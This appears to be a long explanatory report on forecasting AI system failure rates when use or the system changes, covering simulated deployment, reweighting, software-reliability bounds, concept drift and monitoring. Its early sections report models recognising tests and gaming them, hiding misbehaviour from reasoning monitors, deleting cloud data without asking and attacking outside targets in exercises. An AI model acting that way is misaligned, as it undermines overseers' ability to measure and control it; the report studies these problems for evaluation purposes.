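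To test the simulation's realism, the researchers showed a judging model the real and simulated endings of a session and asked which was real. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would pick the simulated one half the time. The judge picked it 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator and 49.5% of the time with all the added information. The researchers had tuned both the simulator and the judge's instructions over eight rounds. In later tests with newer models, the figure was 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

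Some evidence supports the forecasts. The simulation for GPT-5.6 Sol predicted more serious failures than with GPT-5.5, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and OpenAI found an increase of similar size when it monitored its employees' use of the model. It hasn't published the kind of detailed comparison it made for ChatGPT.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its own employees. A monitor flagged 34 serious failures for Astra (0.063%) and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%), a 53% reduction. If the flags are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%. OpenAI says the results are more useful for judging risk inside the company than for measuring safety elsewhere. Its engineers have a different operational profile from most customers.

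### Do models notice that they are being tested?

A measured failure rate is misleading if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. If a model recognises 60% of tests and never fails on those, a true failure rate of 1% will appear as 0.4%.

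Replaying real conversations removes many of the clues that a model is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether sessions were tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, mostly because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and, OpenAI reports, to 5.1% of simulated ones. *Metagaming*, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, occurred in 62% to 76% of samples from alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations. The rate in simulated conversations was close to the rate in real ones.

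Agents seem to find more clues that they are being tested. When a commenter in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* asked what makes models suspect a test, one answer was tool errors and unexpected file changes, which can also occur in real use. In the simulation of employees' tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original sessions, which came from a mix of models, was 0.76%.

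That 9.6% is about 5,200 tasks. Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol would disappear if it would have failed seriously on 39 more of them in real use. OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, and Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags. Awareness is therefore less likely to explain the improvement, though it may not always appear in a model's written reasoning.

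The monitor that flagged the failures also relied on the models' written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning. If, hypothetically, the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious failures but only 45% of Astra's, the true totals would be about 81 for Sol and 76 for Astra, and the two models would be almost equally reliable. Assessors would need the actual detection rates to know how much of the 53% reduction is real.

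Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked outside targets in some simulated cybersecurity exercises, but its reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be fake. The institute couldn't yet tell whether Astra would do the same if it believed the targets were real. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in about half the samples at the highest reasoning setting. Partly for that reason, Apollo concluded that the low failure rates in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

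In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, raised the concern that if future models show far fewer failures, they may have learned to avoid detection rather than to behave better. METR argues that ordinary tests before release can't determine which has happened, and that evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to find out.

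## How far does the figure move when the mix of conditions changes?

The support assistant's failure rate of 4.35% may be out of date six months later, even if nobody has changed the assistant. Let pᵢ and qᵢ be the share and failure rate of condition i at the time of the tests, and pᵢ′ and qᵢ′ the later values. The overall failure rate has then changed by

Q′ − Q = Σ (pᵢ′ − pᵢ)qᵢ + Σ pᵢ′(qᵢ′ − qᵢ).

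The first sum is the effect of *mix change*, which alters only the weights. The second is the effect of *within-condition change*, which alters the failure rates, so new weights cannot correct for it.

Suppose customers start uploading more long non-English documents, which grow from 15% to 30% of requests, while the share of short English documents falls by 15 percentage points. All four failure rates stay the same.

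| Condition | Failure rate | Old share | New share | Effect on Q (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, short | 1% | 65% | 50% | −0.15 |
| English, long | 4% | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| Other, short | 2% | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Other, long | 20% | 15% | 30% | +3.00 |
| Total | | 100% | 100% | +2.85 |

Q rises from 4.35% to 7.2%. In 100,000 requests, the company would see 2,850 more failures from the same assistant.

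If the failure rate for long documents in other languages also rose, from 20% to 24%, Q would reach 8.4%. Under the formula, 2.85 points of the increase come from the change in mix and 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 points from the new failure rate. An analyst could instead use the new failure rates in the first sum and the old weights in the second, which would give 3.45 and 0.6 points. The total is the same, but the first version is more practical because the company can calculate the mix effect from its logs and its old test results.

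The updated figure is less precise than the original. If the company ran its 400 tests in proportion to the old mix, only 60 of them were on long documents in other languages, a condition that now has twice the weight. The standard error of Q grows from 0.96 to 1.63 points, and the 95% interval runs from 4.0% to 10.4%.

### A limit on the change

A company may know roughly how much of its use has moved without knowing which conditions gained or lost. Let δ be the total share gained by the conditions that grew. The others must have lost the same total, because the shares always add up to 1. The gained share fails at a rate of at most q_max, the highest of the condition-specific failure rates, and the lost share failed at a rate of at least q_min, the lowest. Therefore, Q can rise by at most δ(q_max − q_min). The same reasoning limits a fall, so

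|Q′ − Q| ≤ δ(q_max − q_min).

For the assistant, the limit is 0.15 × (20% − 1%) = 2.85 points, and Q rose by exactly that much because all the use that moved went from the safest condition to the riskiest. If the same 15% had moved from short to long English documents, Q would have risen by only 0.45 points.

With only two conditions, any change in the mix moves the overall failure rate by the full limit, which is the change in share multiplied by the difference between the two failure rates. For example, the share of Claude use that is personal is almost 15 percentage points higher at weekends than on weekdays. If a model failed on 2% of personal requests and 5% of the rest, its overall failure rate would be almost 0.45 percentage points lower at weekends.

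Sometimes the company knows nothing about the new mix. Strigini and Littlewood note that an assessor can still give a range for a new environment, provided the reliability in each mode of use stays the same. For the assistant, that range is 1% to 20%, which is too wide to help much, but even rough knowledge of the mix narrows it. If long documents in other languages can't exceed 30% of requests, Q is highest when they reach 30% and all other requests are in the next-riskiest condition, so Q is at most 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 4% = 8.8%.

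The limit is on the absolute change, and even a small absolute change can invalidate a claim of a very low failure rate. If 0.1% of use moves from a condition that almost never fails to one that fails 10% of the time, Q rises by about 10⁻⁴. A failure rate of 10⁻³ would increase by a tenth, but a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ would become about a hundred times higher. Strigini and Littlewood therefore warn that inaccuracies in the profile that hardly affect confidence in a claim of 10⁻³ can seriously undermine a claim of 10⁻⁶.

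### Wohlin's recalculation

To recalculate Q, the company needs a failure rate for each condition. A team that repairs faults as it tests may not have up-to-date rates, because each repair changes them. Wohlin (1995), in *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing*, proposed working from the faults that probably remain. The method is for products such as telephone exchanges, which stay in use for years while their operators add services. Retesting such a system for every possible future profile would be very expensive.

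The procedure has six steps:

1. Take the reliability target from the requirements.
2. Before testing, estimate the number of faults in each part of the program. One way is *capture-recapture*, in which several inspectors search the code separately. The more their findings overlap, the fewer faults they have probably all missed.
3. During testing, record where each fault was, and subtract it from the estimate for that part.
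4. Record how long each part takes to run.
5. Estimate the probability that each remaining fault causes a failure when its part runs.
6. Simulate use under the new profile. Choose parts at random and add up the running time until one of the remaining faults causes a failure.

Wohlin's example is an invented telephone system with four services. Inspectors estimate that it has 15 faults. Testers find seven, and the system meets its target of 50 time units between failures under the expected profile. Eight faults remain. When a remaining fault's service runs, the probability that it causes a failure ranges from 1% to 100%, depending on the fault.

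In the simulation, the new users run Service 1, Service 2 and then Service 1 three more times without failure. A fault in Service 3 then causes a failure, on average halfway through the service. Services 1, 2 and 3 take 2, 1 and 2.5 units, so the first failure comes after 2 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 1.25 = 10.25 units. Other faults appear after further intervals of 1, 6.5, 20, 30, 27 and 75.75 units. Six of the seven intervals are shorter than 50, so Wohlin concludes that the team should look for more faults before the change in use happens.

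The example relies on a single simulated history, and intervals between random failures vary widely, so repeating the simulation many times would give a steadier average. The inputs are harder to improve, because the team has to guess how easily undiscovered faults will cause failures. Wohlin acknowledges that only experience can show whether the procedure predicts the reliability users will see.

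### Why a wrong profile usually makes software look too good

Wohlin expects a team with the wrong profile to overestimate reliability. Usage testing is most thorough where the team expects the most use, so if the team is wrong, customers spend more time in less-tested parts of the program, where more faults remain.

Suppose a program is used under two conditions, each with one fault that causes a failure on 1% of the demands in that condition. The testers believe that the second condition makes up 10% of use, so they give it 100 of their 1,000 tests. Programmers repair each fault as soon as it causes a failure. The 900 tests of the first condition will almost certainly reveal its fault, but the fault in the second condition has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance of going undetected.

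After testing, the software still fails on an average of 0.37% of demands under the second condition. At the 10% share in the testers' profile, that condition would contribute 0.037% to Q. If its real share is 50%, it contributes 0.18%, so the software fails five times as often as the profile implies.

The error leans in one direction because of the repairs. They leave lower failure rates in the conditions the team expected to be common, so most departures from the expected profile raise the overall failure rate. A shift towards the well-tested condition would still lower it. If a team measures failure rates without repairing anything, a wrong profile can just as easily make the software look worse than it is.

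### Bishop's scale factors

Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, worked out how much worse the software could become. Bishop starts with a limit for an unchanged profile. If a fault causes a failure with probability λ per test, its expected failure rate after T tests is λ(1 − λ)ᵀ, as in Frankl and colleagues' model. This is small if λ is large, because testers will have found the fault, and also if λ is small, because the fault rarely does anything. The worst case is λ = 1/(T + 1), and even then the rate is below 1/(eT), where e ≈ 2.718. For N faults, the failure rate after T tests is therefore below

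N/(eT).

With 12 faults and 10,000 tests, the bound is 0.00044, or about one failure in 2,300 demands. The bound depends on programmers repairing each fault as soon as it causes a failure, and on the repairs not changing the other faults' failure rates. The team must also estimate how many faults there were.

To adapt the bound to a new profile, Bishop divides the program into segments, which are stretches of code without branches, and makes four more assumptions:

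- Each fault lies in a single segment.
- A fault causes failures in proportion to how often its segment runs.
- Every line of code is equally likely to contain a fault.
- The only aspect of the profile that matters is how often it makes each segment run.

If segment j has Lⱼ of the program's L lines and runs rⱼ times per test but rⱼ′ times per demand in the field, the bound grows by the *scale factor*

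S = Σ (Lⱼ/L) × (rⱼ′/rⱼ).

Each segment's ratio is how often the segment runs in the field divided by how often it ran in the tests, and S is the average of these ratios, weighted by length.

In Bishop's simplest example, a program has three segments of ten lines: one that always runs and two branches, of which only one runs each time. If testers use the branches equally but customers use one of them 99% of the time, the ratios of customer use to test use are 1, 1.98 and 0.02. Their average is 1, so the bound doesn't change. If testers use one branch 99% of the time and customers use both equally, the ratios are 1, 0.505 and 50, and the bound grows 17-fold, almost entirely because of the branch that testers rarely used.

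S is an average, so it does not cover the case in which all the faults are in the segment with the largest ratio. This is unlikely if there are many faults.

### Testing a reactor program on the wrong inputs

Bishop applied the theory to an experimental program that calculates a reactor's power from sensor readings and determines whether to shut the reactor down. The program ran 10,000 times with each of three kinds of random input. The first made all values equally likely, the second favored values near the middle of each sensor's range, and the third favored values near the ends.

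The table shows how much the bound grows when the program is tested on one kind of input and used on another:

| Tested on | Used on uniform inputs | Used on central inputs | Used on extreme inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform inputs | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.21 |
| Central inputs | 115 | 1.00 | 346 |
| Extreme inputs | 3.20 | 6.17 | 1.00 |

Much of the program's logic checks for readings near the ends of the range. Central inputs rarely triggered these checks, and six of the 140 executable segments never ran. With 12 faults and 10,000 tests, a factor of 346 would raise the bound from 0.00044 to 0.15. By contrast, when the tests used uniform inputs, the factor was at most 1.21 across the profiles Bishop tried.

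The factor of 346 may be too low. Bishop assumed a rate of 1/(eT) for segments that never ran. For 10,000 tests, that rate is 0.000037, but the paper gives it as 0.00037. If the calculation used the larger number, the true factors for central inputs are higher.

Customers might also use the program in a way that none of the three distributions represents. Bishop therefore calculated a maximum by replacing each rⱼ′ with the highest rate at which that segment could run, even if no real input could run every segment that often. The maximum factors were 6.6 for tests on uniform inputs, 10 for extreme inputs and 1,059 for central ones. A team could use this calculation before release to check how much its reliability claim depends on the profile.

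All these factors apply to an upper bound, and the actual failure rate may change much less. Bishop checked the theory against 12 known faults in the program by measuring how often each caused a failure with each kind of input. The failure rate calculated from these faults rose sharply when use switched from central to uniform inputs, but it stayed below the new bound. The failure rate fell when use switched the other way. Bishop also tried the theory on a European Space Agency program with 28 known faults. The factors for switching between two profiles were 1.1 in one direction and 3.8 in the other, and the results were again consistent with the theory.

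Kamavaram and Goševa-Popstojanova (2003), in *Sensitivity of Software Usage to Changes in the Operational Profile*, also concluded that rarely used components are the most sensitive to a new profile. In their online shop example, an occasional buyer reaches the payment page in only about 4% of visits. When they changed the profile to that of a heavy buyer, the possible relative change in use was far larger for payment than for browsing. Their results are upper limits on how much use could change and don't measure failures. But they point out that rarely used components often handle critical jobs, such as recovering from errors.

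### Could testers choose a profile that suits everyone?

The example with two equal branches suggests how to make a reliability bound independent of the profile. Bishop calls a test profile *fair* if it runs each branch in proportion to the amount of code reachable only through that branch. For example, if one branch leads to 30 lines and the other to 140, testers should send 3/17 of the tests down the first and 14/17 down the second. Any increase in the use of one branch is then offset by the decrease in the other, so the scale factor stays at 1.

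This is rarely possible in real programs. If customers make a loop repeat more often than the tests did, the code inside it runs more often and nothing else runs less. Several parts of a program may share a subroutine, so changing the use of one part upsets the balance in the others. Decisions can also depend on each other. If a fair profile required a number to be above 10 in half the tests and above 20 in 90% of them, no set of tests could meet both requirements.

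Testers can get closer to a fair profile by testing rarely used parts separately. If these tests run a segment xⱼ extra times, Bishop replaces rⱼ in the formula with rⱼ + xⱼ/T. In the example with the 99% branch, 1,000 tests would run the other branch about ten times. Adding 490 separate runs of that other branch would reduce the scale factor for equal use from 17 to 0.84.

Bishop still recommends keeping realistic testing, because nobody had tested the theory's assumptions on realistic programs and a perfectly fair profile is usually impossible. Realistic testing also shows what reliability to expect in the field, if the operational profile is right. Bishop would use the theory to choose extra tests and, after release, would monitor how often each segment runs so that the team can update its bound.

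### Did other researchers find such large effects?

Some studies found much smaller effects. Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996), in *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs testing accuracy*, studied a program whose faults they already knew. They applied several *reliability growth models*, which predict future failures from those that occur during testing and repair, and compared the predictions with the program's actual reliability. Errors in the operational profile did not greatly affect the accuracy of the predictions, though the effect depended on how accurately the program had been tested.

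In *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors in Operational Profile*, Chen, Mathur and Rego simulated randomly generated programs and introduced errors into the operational profile. The error in the reliability estimate grew nonlinearly with the error in the profile for all four reliability growth models they tried.

The program with two faults shows how repairs can produce this pattern. Suppose its two conditions each make up half of real use, but the testers give the second condition too few of their 1,000 tests:

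| Share of tests in the second condition | Error in the share (points) | Expected failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 40% | 10 | 1 in 9,800 |
| 30% | 20 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 20% | 30 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 10% | 40 | 1 in 550 |

An error of 10 points adds about 0.004 percentage points to the failure rate, while an error of 40 points adds about 0.18. The second error is four times as large but adds about 50 times as much. If the failure rate in each condition were fixed, it would add only four times as much.

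The amount of testing matters too. With 5,000 tests, even a 10% share for the second condition would leave an expected failure rate of only 1 in 30,000, because the testers would probably have found both faults. This may help explain why the effect Pasquini and colleagues found depended on the testing.

These results are compatible with Bishop's. A moderately wrong profile does little harm if testers have covered every condition well. Bishop's largest factor came from replacing the profile completely, with tests that had never run some of the code. Bishop also calculated worst-case bounds, which allow for faults wherever the tests have not ruled them out, while Pasquini and colleagues measured how accurate predictions were for one program with known faults.

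The effect can also be smaller when users have few choices about what to do next. Wesslén, Runeson and Regnell (2000), in *Assessing the sensitivity to usage profile changes in test planning*, simulated many possible profiles to see how well a planned set of tests would cover each. Uncertainty in the profile mattered less when choices were few, and the number of test cases also mattered.

### Which results apply to learned models?

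The formula for a mix change and the limit on its size apply to any system with measurable conditions, including an AI model. The company needs only the assistant's 20% failure rate on long documents in other languages and the new share of those documents. It doesn't need to know why the assistant fails on them.

Wohlin's method would be difficult to apply to a neural network, which has no list of separate faults to count and remove one at a time. Developers can retrain a model on the failures found in operational testing, most of which would come from common conditions. The model might therefore improve most where they expected the most use, as Wohlin predicts for ordinary software. But retraining can change a model's behaviour in every condition, so the developers would have to measure all the failure rates again before applying new usage weights.

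Bishop's scale factors depend on faults being in particular segments of code. In a standard language model, every token passes through the same layers, so an English document and an equally long one in another language would run the same code equally often. Bishop's formula would give a scale factor of 1 for a shift between them, even though the support assistant fails on 4% of long English documents and 20% of long documents in other languages. Some models send each token to only a few of their sub-networks, so how often each sub-network runs does depend on the request. Using Bishop's formula for these models would first require showing that failures come from particular sub-networks in proportion to how often they run.

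Both methods could still help with the conventional software around a model, such as the code that opens a customer's document and extracts the text.

The counterpart for AI models of Bishop's advice to test rarely used code is to run enough tests in conditions that are rare now but could become common. If the company had divided its 400 tests equally among the four conditions, the standard error after the shift would be 1.33 points instead of 1.63. It would have been slightly lower before the shift too. If no test has failed, the company can use the Bishop–Povyakalo bound to see how many more tests a condition needs in case its share grows. A fair profile in Bishop's sense would keep the reliability bound the same for every mix, but equal testing can't do that for the assistant. Its failure rate would still rise to 7.2%, though the company would have a better estimate of it.

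## Which changes in use cannot be repaired by new weights?

New weights corrected the estimate of the support assistant's failure rate when customers uploaded more long documents in other languages, because the assistant still failed on each kind of document as often as it had in the tests. Suppose instead that the share of each kind of document stays the same, but questions about short English documents get harder and the assistant now fails on 3% of them instead of 1%. The overall failure rate rises by 0.65 × 2 = 1.3 points, from 4.35% to 5.65%. If the company updates the weights from its latest logs, its estimate will still be 4.35%, because the weights haven't changed and the failure rates come from the old tests. For 100,000 requests, the estimate would be 1,300 failures too low.

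Reweighting assumes that the failure rate within each condition stays the same when use changes. This requires demands of each type to have the same probability distribution in the old and new settings, as Salako, Strigini and Zhao explain in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (2021). Statisticians call it *covariate shift* when only the frequency of the recorded features changes, and *concept drift* when the outcome for given features changes too.

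Sometimes the failure rate within a condition changes because the mix of questions has changed in a way the conditions are too coarse to show. Suppose 10% of the questions about short English documents ask for a calculation. The assistant fails on 5.5% of those and 0.5% of the rest, which averages 1%. If calculations grow to half of these questions, the average becomes 3%, although neither rate has changed. The company could correct its figure with new weights only if it had kept separate results for calculations, rather than recording only language and length.

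Logs can also show a change in mix that never happened. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines a model that predicts which customers will leave a service. In one scenario, a fault in combining data made active customers look inactive. They were no more likely to leave than before, but reweighting treated them like customers who really were inactive, and its error was much larger than when the customer population had changed. Similarly, suppose the support company's language detector began labelling some long English contracts as foreign, and these made up 5% of requests. The reweighted figure would rise to 5.15%, but customers would notice no difference. The mix in the logs is not enough to tell whether use has really changed.

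### Do requests get harder within a category?

Data on coding agents suggest that the requests within a category do change. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied requests to Codex and used an AI model to estimate how long each would take an experienced person. Their code implementation category includes both changing a single line and building a whole application. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual users who sent at least one request worth an hour or more of work rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. For eight hours or more, it rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. The share of requests that are long may have grown less, because people who send more requests are more likely to include a long one.

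AI systems tend to fail more often at longer tasks. Anthropic (2026) found that when businesses used Claude through its API, it succeeded at about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take five hours or more. The data are from November 2025, and newer models probably do better at both. But a category that mixes short and long tasks can still hide a large change in difficulty.

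Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) sorted about 400,000 Claude Code sessions into nine kinds of work. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the estimated freelance price of the work rose by about 43% for building software, 34% for operating it and 32% for fixing it. Price is only a rough guide to difficulty. Success rates in sessions that produced code also rose over the period, so any increase in difficulty did not show up as a higher failure rate. An assessor who kept the October failure rates would therefore have overestimated failures in these sessions by April.

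The same study shows that the user can matter as much as the task. Among sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of occupation, novices were at least partly successful in 77%, compared with 91–92% for users with intermediate or greater expertise. If novices' share of sessions grew from 10% to 40%, the failure rate would rise from about 10% to 14% even if the tasks stayed the same. The size of the gap is uncertain because Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and a session that went badly may have made its user look less expert.

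Other kinds of machine learning have the same problem. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) studied models that lost accuracy on new populations. Reweighting recovered little of the loss, but adjusting how the models used their inputs recovered about 90%. The researchers chose datasets in which they expected concept drift, so the result doesn't show how common such drift is.

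A company needs new outcome data to repair a within-condition change. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) gives an example from market research, where language models can stand in for consumers. New weights correct the forecast if the simulated panel has too many young city dwellers. But if the model exaggerates how keen they are to buy the product, the company must correct the model's answers using data from real customers or stop using the forecast.

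### Uses that nobody tested

Reweighting also requires every kind of demand in the field to appear in the tests. If a share u of requests falls in untested conditions and the other requests fail at a rate of Q₀, then

Q ≤ (1 − u)Q₀ + u.

The worst case adds almost the whole untested share to the estimate. Untested photographs in 5% of requests roughly doubled the upper limit for the support assistant, but the effect is much greater for a system that rarely fails:

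| Failure rate in tested conditions | Upper limit with 0.1% untested | With 1% untested | With 5% untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.35% | 4.4% | 5.3% | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

The upper limit on the failure rate is about double the estimate when the untested share of requests equals the tested failure rate. If a system fails once in 100,000 tested requests and one request in every thousand is untested, the limit is about a hundred times the estimate.

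New features can quickly create new uses. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that searching databases and other electronic sources grew from 0.03% to 0.49% of Claude use, probably because Anthropic had added web search. Internet research grew from 0.003% to 0.27% around the launch of a research mode. If a system failed on 0.1% of tested requests and nobody had tested internet research, that growth would raise the upper limit on the overall failure rate from 0.10% to 0.37%, because all the untested requests might fail.

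Requests in a new condition are unlikely to all fail, and a few tests can rule out very high failure rates. If 30 requests drawn at random from the condition all succeed, the company can be 95% confident that the condition's failure rate is below 9.5%. For a condition that makes up 5% of use, this cuts the worst-case addition to the overall failure rate from 5 percentage points to about 0.5.

The company first has to notice the new use. A classifier with a fixed list of labels may give it the nearest existing label, which makes it look like a within-condition change. An "other" label helps if somebody watches its share. Johnston and colleagues left "other" out when they calculated task shares, which is reasonable for comparing known tasks, but a company looking for new uses should keep that label.

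### When users respond to the system

Usage weights normally describe use before a release, and the release may change that use. Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* describes how developers at 500 companies used the coding tool Cursor from July 2025 to March 2026, a period in which much stronger models came out. Low-complexity messages increased by 22% and high-complexity messages by 68%. Developers first did more of the same kind of work, and took on harder tasks only after four to six weeks.

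Suppose half the messages to a coding tool are simple and half are complex. The tool fails on 2% of the simple ones and 20% of the complex ones, or 11% overall. A new model halves both rates. With the old weights, the company would forecast a failure rate of 5.5%. If use then grows as it did at Cursor, complex messages become 58% of the total and the failure rate is 6.2%. People also send 45% more messages, so the number of failures falls by only 18%.

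New weights would correct the failure rate once the shift had happened, but the company doesn't have them on release day. Even if it measured usage in the first month, it might miss most of the shift. New weights would not help if users brought harder versions of the same tasks. Anthropic gives this change in difficulty as a reason why better models may not show higher success rates in its data.

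The evidence that better models caused the change at Cursor is limited. Developers may have become more ambitious because they had more practice, and Melas-Kyriazi describes no comparison group without the new models. For ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues found that changes in conversations caused only small forecast errors between models released a few months apart.

Users may also avoid whatever fails. The support assistant fails on 20% of long documents in other languages, which make up 15 of every 100 requests. If customers stop sending two-thirds of these documents, 90 requests remain and 2.35 of them fail, so the measured failure rate falls from 4.35% to 2.6% even though the assistant has not improved. If the company then halves the failure rate for these documents and the customers return, the overall rate rises to 2.85%, and the better assistant appears less reliable. The company could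 detect this by tracking the number of requests in each condition as well as each condition's share.

### Why does an average say little about security?

Someone searching for failures does not draw requests from the operational profile. Suppose an assistant reveals another customer's details in response to one ordinary request in a million. A customer who makes 1,000 requests has a 0.1% chance of seeing this. An attacker whose guesses succeed 1% of the time would almost certainly cause it within 1,000 attempts. Frankl and colleagues found the same advantage for well-aimed fault-finding tests, but an attacker, unlike a tester, has no reason to report the fault.

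An attacker who finds a request that works may be able to repeat it. On a service with ten million requests a day, ordinary use would cause about ten leaks. If the attacker repeated the successful request 10,000 times, the failure rate would rise a thousandfold, although the attack was only 0.1% of use.

The company could treat attacks as another condition and estimate their share and success rate from its logs. Those estimates might help it plan how many staff it needs to handle incidents, but they would not predict what a determined attacker could do next. As Zhao points out, attackers can choose their inputs in response to the defences, so their behaviour need not follow any profile estimated from past use.

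*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* therefore separates reliability, which assessors can study in ordinary use, from security, where they must consider who might attack and how. A security assessor might report how much effort a skilled team needed to cause a serious failure. A single successful attack would be important evidence even if ordinary users almost never encountered the problem.

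### What evidence survives a change to the system?

A company can also make its test results out of date by changing the system. A change to the model, its instructions, the filters or the document search could alter every qᵢ even if the mix of uses in the logs stayed the same.

The safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. Salako and colleagues argue that this can be too strict, because small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability. The system's record is still relevant after such a change, but it is hard to say how much the change weakens it as evidence.

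Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, worked out what a good record can support if nothing changes. Their main application is self-driving vehicles. The assessor starts with a probability P that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. If it does have one, the assessor assumes nothing about the probability q of a mishap on each demand. After T demands without a mishap, the probability of completing another kT without one is at least the lowest value, over all possible q, of

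[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^((k+1)T)] ÷ [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T].

With P = 0.9 and k = 5, this is 94%. The worst case is a faulty system that has a mishap about once in 2.7T demands. It would have a 69% chance of completing the first T demands without a mishap, but only a 16% chance of completing the next 5T without one.

After a year without a mishap, the assessor could therefore be 94% confident of five more years at the same level of use. If use grows, the vehicles complete those demands sooner. For a fleet that has grown at a steady rate from zero and continues to do so, the same confidence covers only about another year and a half. AI products can grow much faster. The number of weekly Codex users rose more than fivefold between January and June 2026.

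A single mishap would prove that the system has a fault and remove the basis for this confidence. The method therefore can't help with the support assistant's ordinary errors. It might suit a simple safeguard around the assistant, such as a few lines of code that block refunds above a fixed amount. Similarly, Bishop and colleagues find it plausible that a simple safety monitor in a controlled environment has no dangerous faults, but they don't find this plausible for the complex machine-learning functions that control self-driving cars on public roads.

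If the system or its use changes, they suggest keeping the old record only if the assessor can show that the change did not make the system less safe. Salako and colleagues calculated what happens when the assessor is fairly sure of this but not certain. In their example, a company wants 95% confidence that its self-driving car has at most one fatal accident per 100 million miles in a new city. It is already 90% confident that the car meets a target a hundred times stricter in both the new city and an old one.

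Using only evidence from the new city, the company would need 75.5 million miles there without a fatal accident. If it also has 460 million miles without a fatal accident in the old city, and is 95% confident that the car is at least as safe in the new one, the formula reduces the requirement to about 17 million miles. At 80% confidence, the miles from the old city don't reduce the requirement at all.

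More evidence from the old city can even raise the requirement. With 4.6 billion miles from the old city and 95% confidence, it rises to about 58 million miles. The assessor's stated beliefs still allow the car to be extremely safe in the old city and unsafe in the new one, and a very long record in the old city does not rule this out.

An AI developer who wants to reuse evidence from an earlier model also has to justify the belief that the new one is no worse. Fixing known failures is not enough. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to machine-learning systems may make the failure rate fluctuate without clearly improving it.

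### What can a company monitor?

The company can detect a change in the mix quickly by tracking the share of each condition. With 10,000 requests a day, an increase from 15% to 16% is nearly three standard errors, so the company could notice it within a day or two. But tracking shares would miss the harder questions about short English documents, because the share of requests about those documents stays the same.

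To detect those, the company has to grade a sample of answers in each condition. Suppose it grades 100 answers about short English documents each week and investigates if at least four fail. If the failure rate stayed at 1%, the company would have a false alarm about once a year. If the rate rose to 3%, the company would detect the change after about three weeks on average. Grading 400 answers a week and investigating at nine or more failures would give it an 85% chance of detecting that change in the first week, with a similar rate of false alarms.

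Monitoring all four conditions with similar rules would produce about four false alarms a year. Zhao therefore wants monitoring rules to account for repeated decisions. Sampling is also slow to detect rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 answers, a company grading 100 a week would wait almost two years, on average, to see one. It would also miss any failure that its graders can't recognise.

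An alarm doesn't identify the cause. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), a paper on credit-scoring models, first checks whether a change in composition explains a loss of performance, then whether a shift in the recorded features does, and attributes the rest to the model. For the support assistant, this method would wrongly blame the model for the 1.3-point increase. New weights explain none of that increase, but the model hadn't changed and the questions had.

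The company can test the other explanations. It can run its original test requests through the current system to see whether the system has changed, and have the current judge regrade stored answers to see whether the judge has changed. If both results match the originals, the new requests are probably harder. Running the original requests every week would also reveal a model supplier's unannounced changes, but only if they affected those requests.

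Finer conditions can make some of these hidden changes visible in the mix. Johnston and colleagues found that the first request in a Codex conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to need over an hour of human work, so position in the conversation could be a useful condition for a coding agent. The company would notice a shift in position as soon as it updated the shares, but it would still miss differences that its logs don't record.

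The company should decide before release which changes will require new tests. Suppose it has promised that fewer than 6% of requests will fail, and it has run enough tests to ignore sampling error. The estimate of 4.35% leaves a margin of 1.65 points, which any one of these changes could use up:

| Change | Level at the time of the tests | Level at which Q could reach 6% | A third of the way there |
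|---|---|---|---|
| Long documents in other languages replace short English ones | 15% of use | 23.7% | 17.9% |
| Short English documents fail more often | 1% fail | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Requests arrive in untested conditions | 0% of use | 1.7% | 0.6% |

The levels in the third column apply only if one thing changes at a time. If the company uses the last column as its triggers, Q will still be just under 6% when all three changes reach those levels together. The disadvantage is that detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 1.8% takes several times as many graded answers as detecting a rise from 1% to 3%.

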